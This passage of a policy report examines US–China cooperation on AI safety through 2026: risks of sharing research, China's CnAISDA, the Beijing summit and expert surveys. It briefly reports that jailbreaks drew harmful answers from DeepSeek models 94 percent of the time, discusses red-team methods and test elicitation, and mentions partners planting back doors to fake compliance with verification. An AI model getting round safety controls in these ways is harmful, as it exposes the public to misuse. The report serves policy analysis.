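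Similar wording can also hide different aims. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the question at GovAI in 2026, notes that when Chinese and American officials both ask for "controllable" AI, one may mean protecting users and the other protecting domestic technology from foreigners. Kimmel asked 13 people to score the feasibility and value of 12 possible subjects for an official dialogue, some of them from Siddiqui and colleagues' list. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six took part in Track 2 talks or worked on AI safety.

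Both groups thought the subjects valuable. The former officials gave only two of them, nuclear risk and using AI to find and fix security holes in open-source software, a better than even chance of productive talks. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly all of them. The sample was thirteen people, mostly one diplomat's contacts, so it cannot show how far apart the two professions are. Still, the result suggests that people who have negotiated with Beijing are much less impressed by agreement on paper than people who have not.

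### What a rival could learn

Bucknall and colleagues approached the question from the cost side. They were concerned with technical work on AI safety, and asked how working on it with a rival could go wrong. They identified four risks:

1. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, because some safety methods also improve performance or make a system fit to deploy.
2. It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing the work.
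3. It could expose secrets about other technology. For example, a joint study of how AI might attack power grids or networks could require each side to describe its own.
4. It could give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in software the two sides had built together.

They then judged four areas of research against each risk.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
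|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification looks promising for cooperation because it usually means checking an existing claim. A method for confirming how much computing power went into training a model does not make the model better. The main dangers are that inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware and security, and that a partner might build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Joint work also helps because each government is more likely to trust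 a checking method it helped design.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's rules for responding when a model crosses a danger threshold, or a shared definition of an AI incident. Writing them mostly means recording what both sides already know. The risk is more political, since governments and companies have often tried to steer international standards in their own favour.

Shared infrastructure includes computing clusters and research software. Anyone with access to a cluster can use it to build more capable systems as well as safer ones. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do, and testers need techniques for drawing out its best performance, which can be valuable in themselves. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

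No rating in the table is worse than moderate, partly because Bucknall and colleagues chose areas in which cooperation was already emerging or had prominent advocates. The four areas do not include training methods that make a model follow human wishes, though these might be the most useful to a rival. An official with access to classified information might also judge the areas differently. Several of the low ratings depend on partners avoiding the sensitive parts of a subject, which is easier to plan than to do.

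Bucknall and colleagues did not try to rate the benefits of cooperation. Protocols look safe to share largely because they contain little that is new. Verification research is a stronger candidate, and probably the best of the four areas, because it gives away little and could weaken one of the main arguments for racing, that nobody could detect cheating in time.

Bucknall and colleagues also measured existing collaboration between researchers, using a database from the Emerging Technology Observatory. They counted only AI safety papers, whereas the Stanford figures from the decoupling years covered all AI research. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often wrote safety papers with Americans, and it has remained first since. However, a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author, so China was the largest partner in a small part of the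 field. The chart omits 2023 and 2024, when interest in the subject grew fastest, because the data were incomplete.

Yaqi Li argues in China Focus that research ties grew stronger in 2025 while policy ties collapsed. Li cites, among other examples, the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. Signing such a list commits people to very little. Like the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, these research ties did not depend on either government's money. Li contrasts them with climate cooperation, which relied on presidents and their envoys and shrank when Trump withdrew support.

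### A stricter line

On 30 January 2025, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* gave more cautious advice. It accepted that unsafe Chinese AI could harm Americans and recommended building relationships with Chinese experts early. It also suggested that avoiding technical cooperation altogether might be safer.

Many safety techniques can serve other purposes, in three main ways. Some work for other purposes without modification. Training a model on human ratings can teach it to respect freedom and equality, or teach it Communist Party ideology. Other techniques are easy to repurpose, so a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can help train it to do so. Others lead to unexpected discoveries. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short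 of advanced chips.

RAND drew a further lesson from permissive action links, the nuclear locks that the United States had shared with the Soviet Union. American officials decided not to share the technology with Pakistan, fearing that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall danger. This is the same objection that Imbrie and Kania raised. The history also supports early contact, since previous dealings between American and Soviet experts made sharing easier, while a lack of contact hindered it with both Pakistan and China.

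RAND partly accepted the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will find most of these techniques anyway, but thought that even a few months' delay could matter if progress sped up. The case for delay has become stronger as AI has taken over more of AI research.

RAND favored cooperation on managing risk, "red lines" that no system should cross, the experience of running a safety institute, and incident reporting. Americans might be the ones who learn more about incident reporting, because all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how such a scheme might work.

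RAND and Bucknall's group agree about protocols. They seem to disagree about technical work, but RAND's commentary did not examine verification research. Its examples are mostly training methods, tests for dangerous capabilities and research into models' internal workings. A ban on all technical cooperation would be easier for officials to enforce than a list of permitted subjects, but it would also rule out joint work on the verification methods that any serious agreement would need.

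### One test, step by step

The subjects that Siddiqui and colleagues listed for official talks included testing whether a chatbot would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. An epidemic crosses borders, and neither government wants a terrorist group to cause one. Threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also ranked among the highest when Kimmel combined the scores for feasibility and value.

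The test does much less well on risk. A good test needs questions written by people who know how to make pathogens, and the questions or the correct answers may be dangerous. Testers also need methods for drawing out the model's full abilities. The score is also dangerous because anyone trying to build a model that is good at making weapons could use it to measure progress. The two countries therefore have their clearest common interest in a subject that is among the riskiest to work on together.

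The difficulty eases when the task is broken into parts. Taken together, the two studies suggest an order, from cheapest to most sensitive:

1. Agree that developers should run such a test, and at what point before release.
2. Agree on what kind of result should stop a release.
3. Use the same software to run tests, while each side keeps its own questions.
4. Develop ways to prove that a developer ran the test and reported the result truthfully.
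5. Exchange the questions and the methods for drawing out a model's abilities.

Officials could begin the first two steps without revealing secrets. The fourth is a form of verification research, and Bucknall and colleagues cite early experiments with secure computing environments that keep test data private. The fifth carries most of the danger, and a country could reasonably stop before it.

Part of the third step happened without any official agreement. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and an analysis of how Chinese and foreign models performed against it. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, software developed by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had made the software public, so the Chinese researchers could use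 it without negotiating access.

### A Chinese counterpart

Any further step would need a Chinese institution to work with. When RAND published its advice, China had no national AI safety institute, and RAND thought that Americans could deal with the several Chinese bodies doing similar work. In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched CnAISDA at an event alongside the Paris summit. The main study of it, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Carnegie, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents.

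They credit the new body to a small set of well-connected people, chiefly Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Yi Zeng, who wanted a Chinese equivalent of the safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced at Bletchley. The idea gained support at a Beijing conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panelists responded warmly to Max Tegmark's remarks about a Chinese institute. A month later, the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to bid for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a Chinese safety network, but no official announcement came for months.

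The rivalry helps explain why CnAISDA is a network rather than an agency. It joins existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab, the government think tank CAICT and the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The government therefore did not have to choose one of them over the others, or give anyone the power to hold back Chinese developers while it wanted them to grow. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes from existing organisations, so the form alone does not suggest a lack of interest.

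The name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese, which Singer and colleagues think may be the founders' way of stressing safety to foreigners and growth at home.

The founders have good links to the leadership. Xue advises the State Council, and Xi has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning agency, later confirmed that the body had government support.

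Singer and colleagues were much less sure that CnAISDA had any authority. They found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. Its website was only in English. CnAISDA did not test models itself, though some of its members did. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had little connection to AI and did work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggested the center might be there to provide administrative support or speak for industry. They also thought the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that people worried about catastrophic risks were a minority in Chinese AI policy.

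These doubts matter for the narrow subjects because CnAISDA could probably discuss protocols or definitions of an incident, but it had no power to make a Chinese company run a pathogen test. It is unclear whether it could have persuaded anyone who had that power.

The founding director of the US safety institute resigned soon after Trump took office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In March, the department had put BAAI on the Entity List. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but it is unclear which technical work on AI it allows, so cautious American researchers might well stay away. This weakens Li's argument that research ties are hard for governments to break.

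### Xi's remarks and the Shanghai plan

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, following the first in 2018. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the official account, which is mostly about strengthening China's AI. Xi wanted China to achieve superiority in AI, improve its own chips and software, and use AI to speed up science. He also described the risks as "unprecedented" and called for new laws and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

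Specialists interpreted the meeting differently. The newsletter ChinaTalk said the passage on safety went further than Xi had in 2018, and possibly further than anything he had said on the subject. It also noted that the wording resembled the document CnAISDA had handed out in Paris, which asked for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic risks. Singer and colleagues also thought CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, described the meeting as more evidence that the United States and China had passed "the point of no return" in building separate AI systems.

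These readings are compatible, since Xi could want independence from American technology and still fear accidents with Chinese technology. There is little evidence that CnAISDA influenced him. Chinese officials use similar phrases about monitoring, warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics, so his speechwriters could have written them without the Paris document. The published account does not specify which risks he meant. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* identifies the lecturer that day as Zheng Nanning, an engineer known for work on self-driving vehicles. He is not one of the founders whom Singer and colleagues profile.

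A proposed test of CnAISDA's influence was how seriously top leaders treated frontier safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and whether firm commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the conference on 26 July, three days after the White House published its own strategy. The Chinese plan stressed international collaboration and helping other countries build AI capacity. Li also backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai.

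CnAISDA hosted well-attended panels with foreign experts, including some on verification. It also renewed safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024, adding slightly more on frontier risks. DeepSeek had signed the first version but not the second. By October, Singer, Elmgren and Guest had concluded in AI Frontiers that Chinese policy put development and growth ahead of safety, and that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action. They noted that no Chinese signatory of the international commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere also had a patchy record.

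The plan did little to advance the bilateral talks that American specialists wanted. Beijing preferred to work through the United Nations and other large bodies, and Washington particularly objected to that route. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

### A selected circle

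The same few Chinese figures appear throughout this work, from CnAISDA to the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Western specialists who learn about China from them may conclude that Chinese policy reflects their own worries. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese political language, called this an "imagined convergence" and named Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer among those encouraging it.

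Its best evidence is a set of standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025, to take effect that November. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Sample questions connected with the standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. A company must satisfy the regulator before it can legally launch a model, whereas the safety commitments of December 2024 were voluntary. Ten of the 17 companies that made those commitments contributed to the standards, as did two scientists who had written a paper on AI safety with Singer and Sheehan.

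China Media Project also put questions to Chinese chatbots. Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings, but when asked about Taiwan, its model denied that the island had ever had a "democratization process". In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (2026), a participant in private talks made a similar point, that the two sides understand "AI safety" very differently.

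The best reply is that much of the evidence for Chinese concern comes from outside meetings. Siddiqui and colleagues worked from documents. Xi was speaking to the Politburo, not a foreign audience, although the leadership chose what to publish. Interest in AI risk also extends beyond the people usually cited. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* draws on more than 60 media sources in mainland China. One outlet accurately summarised an essay by Dario Amodei and called him "gentle and elegant", although he supports the chip controls and the essay portrays the Communist Party as a grave threat.

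Members of the circle may also be worth meeting because of their unusual access to policymakers. Sheehan argued in 2024 that Chinese academics have a direct route to policymakers, and in an interview with China Media Project he ranked Yao among the computer scientists to whom the government listens most. Asked what China's leaders understood about AI, he said "we don't really know". Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also treats leading scientists' views as clues to policy, but finds that some of those views are not very developed.

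The reply is a stronger argument for narrow cooperation than for a treaty. Two governments can agree on a pathogen test while disagreeing completely about Taiwan, and a regulator that already makes companies test their models on 2,000 questions could add some about pathogens without building a new system. But the standards show that in 2025 Beijing made political tests a condition of launching a model and left most work on catastrophic risk voluntary. Meeting a wider range of Chinese scholars would give foreigners a more accurate picture of Chinese opinion, but it would not change Beijing's priorities.

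## The return of official dialogue, January to August 2026

Specialists spent much of 2025 working out which subjects the two governments could safely discuss, while the governments barely talked about AI. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 to calm a trade war. China raised AI there as a general area for cooperation, according to CNAS (2026), but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no further talks followed.

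The Busan terms were mostly about trade, and either side could reverse them. Washington lowered some tariffs and delayed by a year a rule that would have extended its export controls to affiliates of restricted companies. Beijing suspended its strictest controls on rare earths, minerals that many industries depend on, and promised to buy American soybeans.

### What specialists expected after Busan

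In December 2025, Lin and colleagues asked former officials and China experts 17 questions about US–China relations. Most of the 79 who replied had more than 20 years' experience and were proficient in Mandarin. About a third expected relations to become more cooperative in 2026, a third expected more antagonism, and the rest expected little change.

They were gloomier about the Busan promises. Just over half expected both governments to keep some commitments and fall short on others, and 34 percent expected neither to deliver. Another 13 percent thought Washington would keep its word and Beijing would not, while nobody predicted the reverse. One respondent expected both sides to keep all their commitments. (Lin and colleagues give this as 3 percent, which fits one person only if about half the sample or fewer answered the question.)

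The reported questions did not cover AI, but the answers show that respondents had little faith in promises between the two governments, and any AI agreement would need that faith. Lin and colleagues think past experience may explain the low trust in Beijing. Under a trade deal from Trump's first term, China bought only 58 percent of the American exports it had promised to buy.

*The Trump–Xi Summit* (Harding and Smith 2026), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed any easing of the chip controls, reviewed China's record on its commitments as of May 2026. China seemed on course to buy the soybeans and had generally carried out some steps that outsiders could easily verify. It had done less about the chemicals used to make fentanyl, where it had arrested seven people and shut down more than 200 websites but announced no convictions. This roughly matches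 what most of the December respondents predicted. The pattern is discouraging for AI, because a promise to test a model properly before release is much harder to check than soybean purchases, and about as hard to check as a promise to police chemical suppliers.

### Mythos and the weakness of Chinese safeguards

AI moved up the agenda in April. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave access to selected organisations, eventually 150 in 15 countries, so that they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. The US Treasury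 was soon helping the largest American banks to patch their software. By early May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading preparations for AI talks with China, but Beijing had not yet named his counterpart, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026).

In the same week as the Mythos announcement, Foreign Affairs published *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), a detailed case for technical cooperation. It began with the weak safeguards on Chinese models. US government testers had found that DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open model, accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models did. Standard jailbreaks (tricks for bypassing a model's safety controls) drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American ones. Criminals can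 use a Chinese model as easily in the United States as in China, so Americans would benefit if Chinese developers tested more carefully.

Knight and Singer suggested that the two countries discuss how to look for dangers and keep quiet about what they find.

| Subject | What the two sides could discuss | What each should keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Red teams, which attack a model to expose its weaknesses | How to set up the exercises, and how to use other AI models as the attackers | The particular tactics that work |
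| Laboratory studies of misuse | Laboratory security, and harmless experiments that can stand in for dangerous ones | How experts draw help out of a model, and the dangerous knowledge itself |
| Safeguards | Content filters and usage limits placed around a finished model | Anything that needs access to the model's inner workings |

In the laboratory studies, researchers with different levels of skill would work in a secure facility. Observers would measure whether help from an AI system let them make a compound faster or more accurately than they could with published literature alone. RAND had worried in 2025 that almost any technical exchange could leak something useful. Knight and Singer's division partly addresses this concern, although a rival could still learn a lot from how a well-run red team is organised.

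The DeepSeek figures give more reason to want careful Chinese testing than to expect talks to produce it. A Chinese company could learn American methods and still decide that using them would cost too much. Knight and Singer partly concede this, saying that cooperation is only as valuable as the technical capacity each side brings and that China needs to build more. Someone who wanted tighter chip controls, so that fewer Chinese models reached the market, could cite the same figures.

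Their precedent is gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of heritable genes and set up a national ethics committee. Chinese rules now largely match Western ones, at least on paper. This shows that foreign criticism can help change Chinese regulation without a treaty. But He Jiankui was one scientist who had embarrassed the state, and the leadership gave up nothing it wanted by stopping him, whereas it strongly wants AI.

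Anyone who downloads an open model can remove the protections its developer added. MacCarthy and Schonander regard this as an unsolved technical problem that would suit joint work. They warn against using the talks to press China to give up open models, because Beijing would see this as an attack on its companies and it would be awkward for a US administration that promotes open models itself.

### The Beijing summit

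Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. They agreed to reframe the relationship as one of "constructive strategic stability", according to the official Xinhua account cited in Caixin's *U.S., China Forge ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’ in Beijing Summit* (2026). On the first day, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. He thought Beijing was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) quotes him describing the plan as putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the models and taking them to the world.

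Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to propose them to a competitor. On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not formally announced one by then.

The two governments' descriptions did not quite match. Bessent was specifically concerned that a terrorist or criminal might get hold of a powerful model, while the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman talked about promoting both the development and the governance of AI for the benefit of humanity. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested that the two countries "check brakes before setting off", which could cover almost any safety subject. The delegations had gone to Geneva in 2024 expecting different conversations, and nothing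 published in May 2026 ruled out the same thing happening again.

Xi and Trump avoided the issue of chip curbs at their May summit. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing, which was in less of a hurry for relief from the curbs as it worked towards making its own chips. Washington was meanwhile loosening the rules without asking for anything on safety. In December 2025 Trump reversed American policy and began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Reuters reported during the summit that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it. Specialists had warned for years against trading chips for safety, and neither government seems to have proposed doing so in May.

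### How much to ask of the talks

Scott Singer wrote just before the summit that 2026 was a much better time for talks than 2024, because both sides now took the most extreme risks seriously. He cited the Shanghai AI Lab's tests of frontier models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said that their results resembled his own company's. Singer wanted the two governments to begin with testing and to consult the leading AI companies first, since the companies know best which details would give away secrets. He also warned officials that the companies have interests of their own.

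In July, Matt Sheehan set out his approach, AI safety in parallel, in which each country would reduce the dangers for its own reasons and share what it learned. He called trust between the two governments "both unrealistic and unnecessary". Talks would instead build each side's confidence that the other understands the problem. If Chinese officials say they take a danger very seriously and are testing for it, the Americans cannot take their word for it, but over several meetings they can usually tell whether the officials have thought hard about the danger. That judgment, combined with a sober view of Chinese interests, would help the Americans predict what China might do.

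Sheehan also thought Americans could learn from parts of China's system for regulating AI, though he did not want Washington to copy it, because much of it conflicts with American ideas about free speech. Over four years, Chinese regulators had built a system in which companies register their models and test them against standards written by experts from industry, universities and government, and this had not dramatically slowed innovation. The system began as a way to control online information and now also covers labels on AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, increasingly, AI agents.

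Sheehan's method of talking to officials reveals what those officials understand, but the people who decide how a Chinese company tests its models may never take part. He does not fully address this gap. An American delegation would have a similar difficulty, since the executive order of June 2026 left testing voluntary. Sheehan admits that parallel action may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops, but he does not say what would persuade him that it was.

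MacCarthy and Schonander took up his idea and made it stricter. They wanted experts in key agencies to meet regularly and share how they assess and reduce a short list of risks, without bargaining or seeking a treaty or even shared norms. Their model was the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In their account, each president already believed that humans should keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Jake Sullivan remembers the statement as harder to reach than that, and the model would not work for any limit that one side did not already want.

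Others hoped for more than an exchange. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggested a crisis mechanism in which the governments would define red lines for cyberattacks, biosecurity and military escalation. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed shared but non-binding guidelines for releasing frontier models. He argued that without them, malicious users would pick whichever country's model was least restrictive. He also wanted the two sides to share examples of attempted misuse and set up an emergency hotline, but he doubted that either would accept binding limits on military AI.

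Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a poor history. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the PLA did not connect the call. Kimmel recalls this episode and fears that an AI hotline would also go unused. A line that technical staff use to exchange routine warnings would probably hold up better than one that ministers use only in emergencies, because its users would already know one another.

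Some advocates made the case in competitive terms. A commentary in Townhall (2026), a conservative site, argued that a shared threat can hold an arrangement together without trust. It called for one sentence on AI risk in a joint statement and a designated official on each side. Jeannette Chu, who oversaw export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society audience in July that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going". In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, she adds that cutting off contact means losing the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument to use on a sceptical Congress, but using it in public makes the talks a little harder to hold, because it confirms what Chinese officers may long have suspected about why Americans want strategic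 talks.

MIRI wants a much more ambitious agreement, an international halt to the most advanced AI development. It first posted its collection of Chinese statements in April 2026 and presents them as showing a desire to coordinate. Later additions include Xi's July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in which he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In the collection, Chinese scientists go further than officials. On a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders in April, Yi Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence from bringing catastrophic risk.

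Someone persuaded by MIRI's collection of statements could fairly object that Sheehan asks for too little. Washington has never offered Beijing a serious limit on both countries' most advanced AI systems, so nobody knows whether Beijing would refuse one. The statements justify making a more demanding proposal, but they are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond. Only one of them, on nuclear weapons, commits China to forgo a use of AI, and several of the official ones call for rules made through the United Nations, which the Trump administration has rejected.

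### The sceptics

Few specialists appear to have argued against holding any talks during these months. The sharpest critics accepted talks but objected to what they feared the talks would become.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. Shortly before the summit, McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety." Any agreement, he wrote, "would be impossible to verify—and China is unlikely to abide by it." His reasoning runs as follows:

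1. Fear of falling further behind the United States drives China's AI policy much more than fear of terrorists with AI models.
2. China is only about eight months behind and believes it can catch up, so it will refuse any limit that would stop it.
3. Tighter chip controls could widen the gap to between 18 and 24 months. China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, so it depends heavily on theirs.
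4. Facing a large and growing American lead, Beijing would welcome an agreement that put even modest limits on American AI. It would also comply, because superior American models would help Washington catch it cheating.

McGuire wants a deal eventually, unlike people who see racing as a substitute for one. In the meantime, he would hold a narrow dialogue on safety that excludes chips. MacCarthy and Schonander criticise him for treating the talks as an arms negotiation, but in this essay he says Trump should not seek an agreement in Beijing and should instead create the conditions for a later one.

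McGuire's argument is weakest where it assumes that pressure would lead Beijing to comply. If Beijing refuses limits because it fears falling behind, a policy designed to increase that fear could just as easily make it try harder to catch up. McGuire's confidence that better American models would detect cheating is also hard to reconcile with his claim that no agreement could be verified, unless he expects verification to improve very quickly. His plan also required Washington to close the loopholes in its chip controls, but Washington was approving sales of the H200 at the time.

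McGuire thinks Chinese leaders see arms control as a trick that strong countries use on weaker ones, partly because China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into their first serious agreements in 1963. But China had its own nuclear scare in 1969, when its leaders left Beijing after border fighting with the Soviet Union because they feared a Soviet strike. They did not turn to arms control afterwards, so a frightening AI accident might not lead to an agreement either.

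The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supported talks but opposed signing any agreement. It has no particular expertise on China, and its argument would apply to any rival. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* predicts that AI agreements would fail as two earlier treaties did, because a compliant research programme looks just like a cheating one. The naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships until Japan withdrew and exceeded the limits, leaving the other navies still organised around them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built an enormous weapons programme. The convention had no inspection system, though, so the Soviet case is mainly an argument against promises that nobody can check. R Street also objected to Bessent's role, saying that the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety".

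Harding and Smith did not discuss the AI dialogue itself, but it could become part of the pattern they described. They wrote that Beijing always keeps another high-level meeting on the calendar, and that American officials then hold back from competitive measures for fear of spoiling it. The warning was timely because Trump and Xi might meet up to three more times in 2026. In its commentary before the summit, CNAS responded to this kind of worry by arguing that good diplomacy also conveys firm messages, including how Washington would respond to particular Chinese actions.

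Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, came closest to opposing the channel altogether. He told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. He is not a China specialist, but the dialogue would need some support in Congress to last.

### What Chinese scholars wanted

Chinese scholars had been asking for official talks since the start of the year. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the government channel to reopen, and in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. More essays appeared around the summit. AI Safety in China summarised several and noted that they did not represent official policy.

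Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and asked for narrow work where interests overlap, such as exchanges on safety testing, simulated AI emergencies, and a way to communicate about incidents. Her main worry was that one government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Xiao (2026), *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, also criticises Washington for treating China only as a rival and letting the language of an AI race dominate its policy. It does not mention the poor safeguards on Chinese models that Knight and Singer had just described, and so places the blame for the lack of cooperation almost entirely on the American side.

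Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the nuclear statement. He suggested that other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, could join it, and that China and the United States could agree on more detailed rules for assessing the risks. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two sides would have to settle which uses were acceptable. That would mean addressing the early-warning and targeting questions that Biden and Xi left out, and each military would have to reveal something about its systems.

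Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on incidents, testing methods and deepfake detection, provided they were reciprocal. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into systems of risk assessment that Washington alone had defined. Her essay came out on 14 May, the day Bessent spoke of rolling out American practices and values to the world, which, if he meant it literally, is what she said China would refuse.

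These scholars' views were close to Sheehan and Singer's. In these summaries, none of them asked for chips in return for cooperation on safety. This may reflect the reduced urgency that MLex noticed, or they may have left the subject to officials. Some Chinese analysts already saw American policy softening. After the summit, Fudan University's centre for AI governance described Washington as moving from blanket restrictions on chips towards selective, conditional approval.

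### A survey and a forecast

The Council on Foreign Relations was surveying its members and partner institutes abroad on the future of AI when the summit took place. It collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that respondents scored how coherent they expected global AI governance to be by 2035, where 100 means that all major countries follow common, enforced rules. The median score was 29, and more than 80 percent of respondents gave a score below 50.

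Respondents to the CFR survey most often chose a deal between the United States and China as the likeliest route to a binding multilateral agreement. A respondent could choose this answer while expecting no binding rules at all. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, call such a deal "a dim prospect". They also write that more than 70 percent see a serious accident as the likeliest trigger for change, but the full results show only that more than 70 percent think an accident would make governance more coherent if one happened.

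Respondents were not asked whether they specialized in China, but probably few did. Of those who gave a location, 84 percent lived in North America and 3 percent in East Asia and the Pacific. The largest professional group, at 28 percent, worked in international relations or security studies. The results are useful for showing what the American foreign policy world expects. The former negotiators whom Kimmel polled that summer are a much smaller group, but they know more about the particular obstacles.

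Since March 2024, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events, have been answering a narrower question: *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). It concerns a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. The combined forecasts hardly moved for most of a year.

| Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
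| October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| August 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |

The readings barely changed between October and July, a period that included Biden and Xi's nuclear statement, Trump's return to office and the release of DeepSeek's R1. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* shows a dip in August among 140 forecasters, but it is small enough to be noise. The August reading came nine months before the Beijing summit, so none of these readings reflects the new dialogue, and a current figure could differ.

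A separate question asked when the two countries would sign such a treaty. Its probabilities should be somewhat higher, because a country normally has to sign a treaty before becoming a party to it. In January 2025 Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* stood at 35 percent by 2030, based on only 19 forecasters. By August the figure had fallen to 26 percent, still ten points above the main question. Even at 26 percent, a treaty this decade is unlikely. Neither question measures the kind of success Sheehan has in mind, because officials could exchange safety methods for years without signing anything.

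### A summer without a meeting

Bessent had said the AI talks could start within four to eight weeks of the summit, which meant mid-July at the latest. China did not confirm that timetable, and no meeting took place in that period.

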